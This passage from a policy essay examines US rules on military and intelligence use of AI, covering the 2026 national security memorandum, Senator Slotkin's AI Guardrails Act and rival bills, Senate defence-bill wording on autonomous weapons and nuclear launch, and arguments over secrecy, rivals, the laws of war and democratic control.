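Both can be right, because the memorandum gives government more control over its suppliers while publishing fewer limits on government itself. Under the policy, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or significantly change it without their approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct against the policy, so a company that asks for a restriction during negotiations and then accepts a refusal might keep its contract.

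EPIC's objection may also become outdated. The memorandum called for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days (by early September 2026), and for that policy to resemble M-25-21 where appropriate. It also called for a classified annex. If officials put the new prohibitions in the annex, outsiders won't know whether agencies face stricter or looser limits than they did in 2024.

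The memorandum tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, so the White House apparently believed in June 2026 that the public had access to better models than the government did. This is some evidence against the idea that the most capable AI naturally collects in government hands.

### Bills in Congress

A statute would be harder to remove than a presidential memorandum. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor people in the United States without a legal basis specific to each person or group. It would also bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

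The surveillance limit applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by buying records from a broker. It would cover the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. It wouldn't cover ICE or the FBI, and it doesn't require a judge's approval.

Only the limit on autonomous weapons has a waiver. The defence secretary could suspend the limit for a particular system for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that the system was no more likely to go against the commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job. Certifying this would require someone to measure how often the human operators go against that intent. The secretary would also have to notify Congress within five days. The bill gives individuals no new right to sue.

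The Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance and autonomous killing, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. But NSPM-11 ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes that update as pending. Slotkin's bill cites the January 2023 directive, so a looser later version would not satisfy it.

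Other Democrats introduced competing bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch, but wouldn't restrict semi-autonomous weapons or systems that the military classes as defensive, Responsible Statecraft reported. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another, which he drafted during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Slotkin expected the annual defence bill to include her limits (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee instead mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on defence, and the Republican majority accepted the wording. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the wording requires that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that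 the systems record how they select targets. It also requires the military to log failures and near misses, and bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The committee's text is less specific than the rival bills about domestic surveillance, which was half of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also largely endorses autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

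None of this was law in early December 2026. Senate Democrats had blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's version had got no further than committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open past 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Congress had not published the text of a deal, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped. If no bill passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the sponsors will have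 to start again.

### The case for exemptions

Governments have serious reasons for treating defence and intelligence differently.

Secrecy is the most familiar argument against binding government to the same rules. If an intelligence service publishes which faces its software fails to recognise, the people it is looking for can use that information to avoid detection. A lawsuit could reveal the same details, and an agency that fears exposure may avoid a useful tool.

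This is a good argument against public registers of secret systems, but a much weaker one against prohibitions. The Senate committee could ban AI from launching nuclear weapons without revealing how the launch system works. Reviewers with security clearances also reduce the conflict, because they can examine a system without publishing its flaws. The argument for secrecy is weakest for tools that officials use openly in the street, such as the immigration agents' face-scanning app.

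Defenders of exemptions also point to rivals. NSPM-11 argues that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If an enemy's drones can choose targets in a fraction of a second, an army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose soldiers and perhaps the war. Testing rules can do similar harm if they delay a defence against an attack already under way.

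That argument is strongest against a ban on building weapons, because a country that obeys one can't quickly catch up with a rival that cheats. The Soviet biological programme shows that this danger is real. The argument is weaker against Slotkin's limit on autonomous weapons, which the defence secretary could waive in extraordinary circumstances. It hardly supports an exemption for domestic surveillance, because China tracking its own citizens with AI would give the Pentagon no military reason to track Americans.

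Soldiers also have different legal duties in war. They may kill an enemy fighter without warning or trial, which no police officer or company may do. They must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Rules requiring notice, consent or an appeal would make no sense on a battlefield.

So a single rule for all users doesn't suit combat. An exemption limited by purpose fits better, because it can leave targeting to the law of armed conflict and restore civilian rules when the military lends the system to a police force. The difference in duties also doesn't justify exempting everything an army does, since a base that uses AI to choose which job applicants to interview is doing the same work as a private employer.

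The hardest argument to answer is about democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress, who direct the armed forces through an open chain of command. If a private company, a panel of experts or a judge can stop a lawful operation, unelected people are making military decisions. NSPM-11 makes a version of this argument when it says public trust in the military rests on an unbroken chain of command and accountability. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on similar grounds, and the argument would also apply to reviewers who could veto individual operations.

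The argument for democratic control of the military favours limits that Congress writes. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so a statute on autonomous weapons would exercise that control. Reviewers with security clearances would also be consistent with democratic control if they reported to elected committees and left commanders in charge. A secret annex that the president can rewrite alone is harder to defend on these grounds, because neither voters nor most of their representatives can tell what the military is allowed to do.
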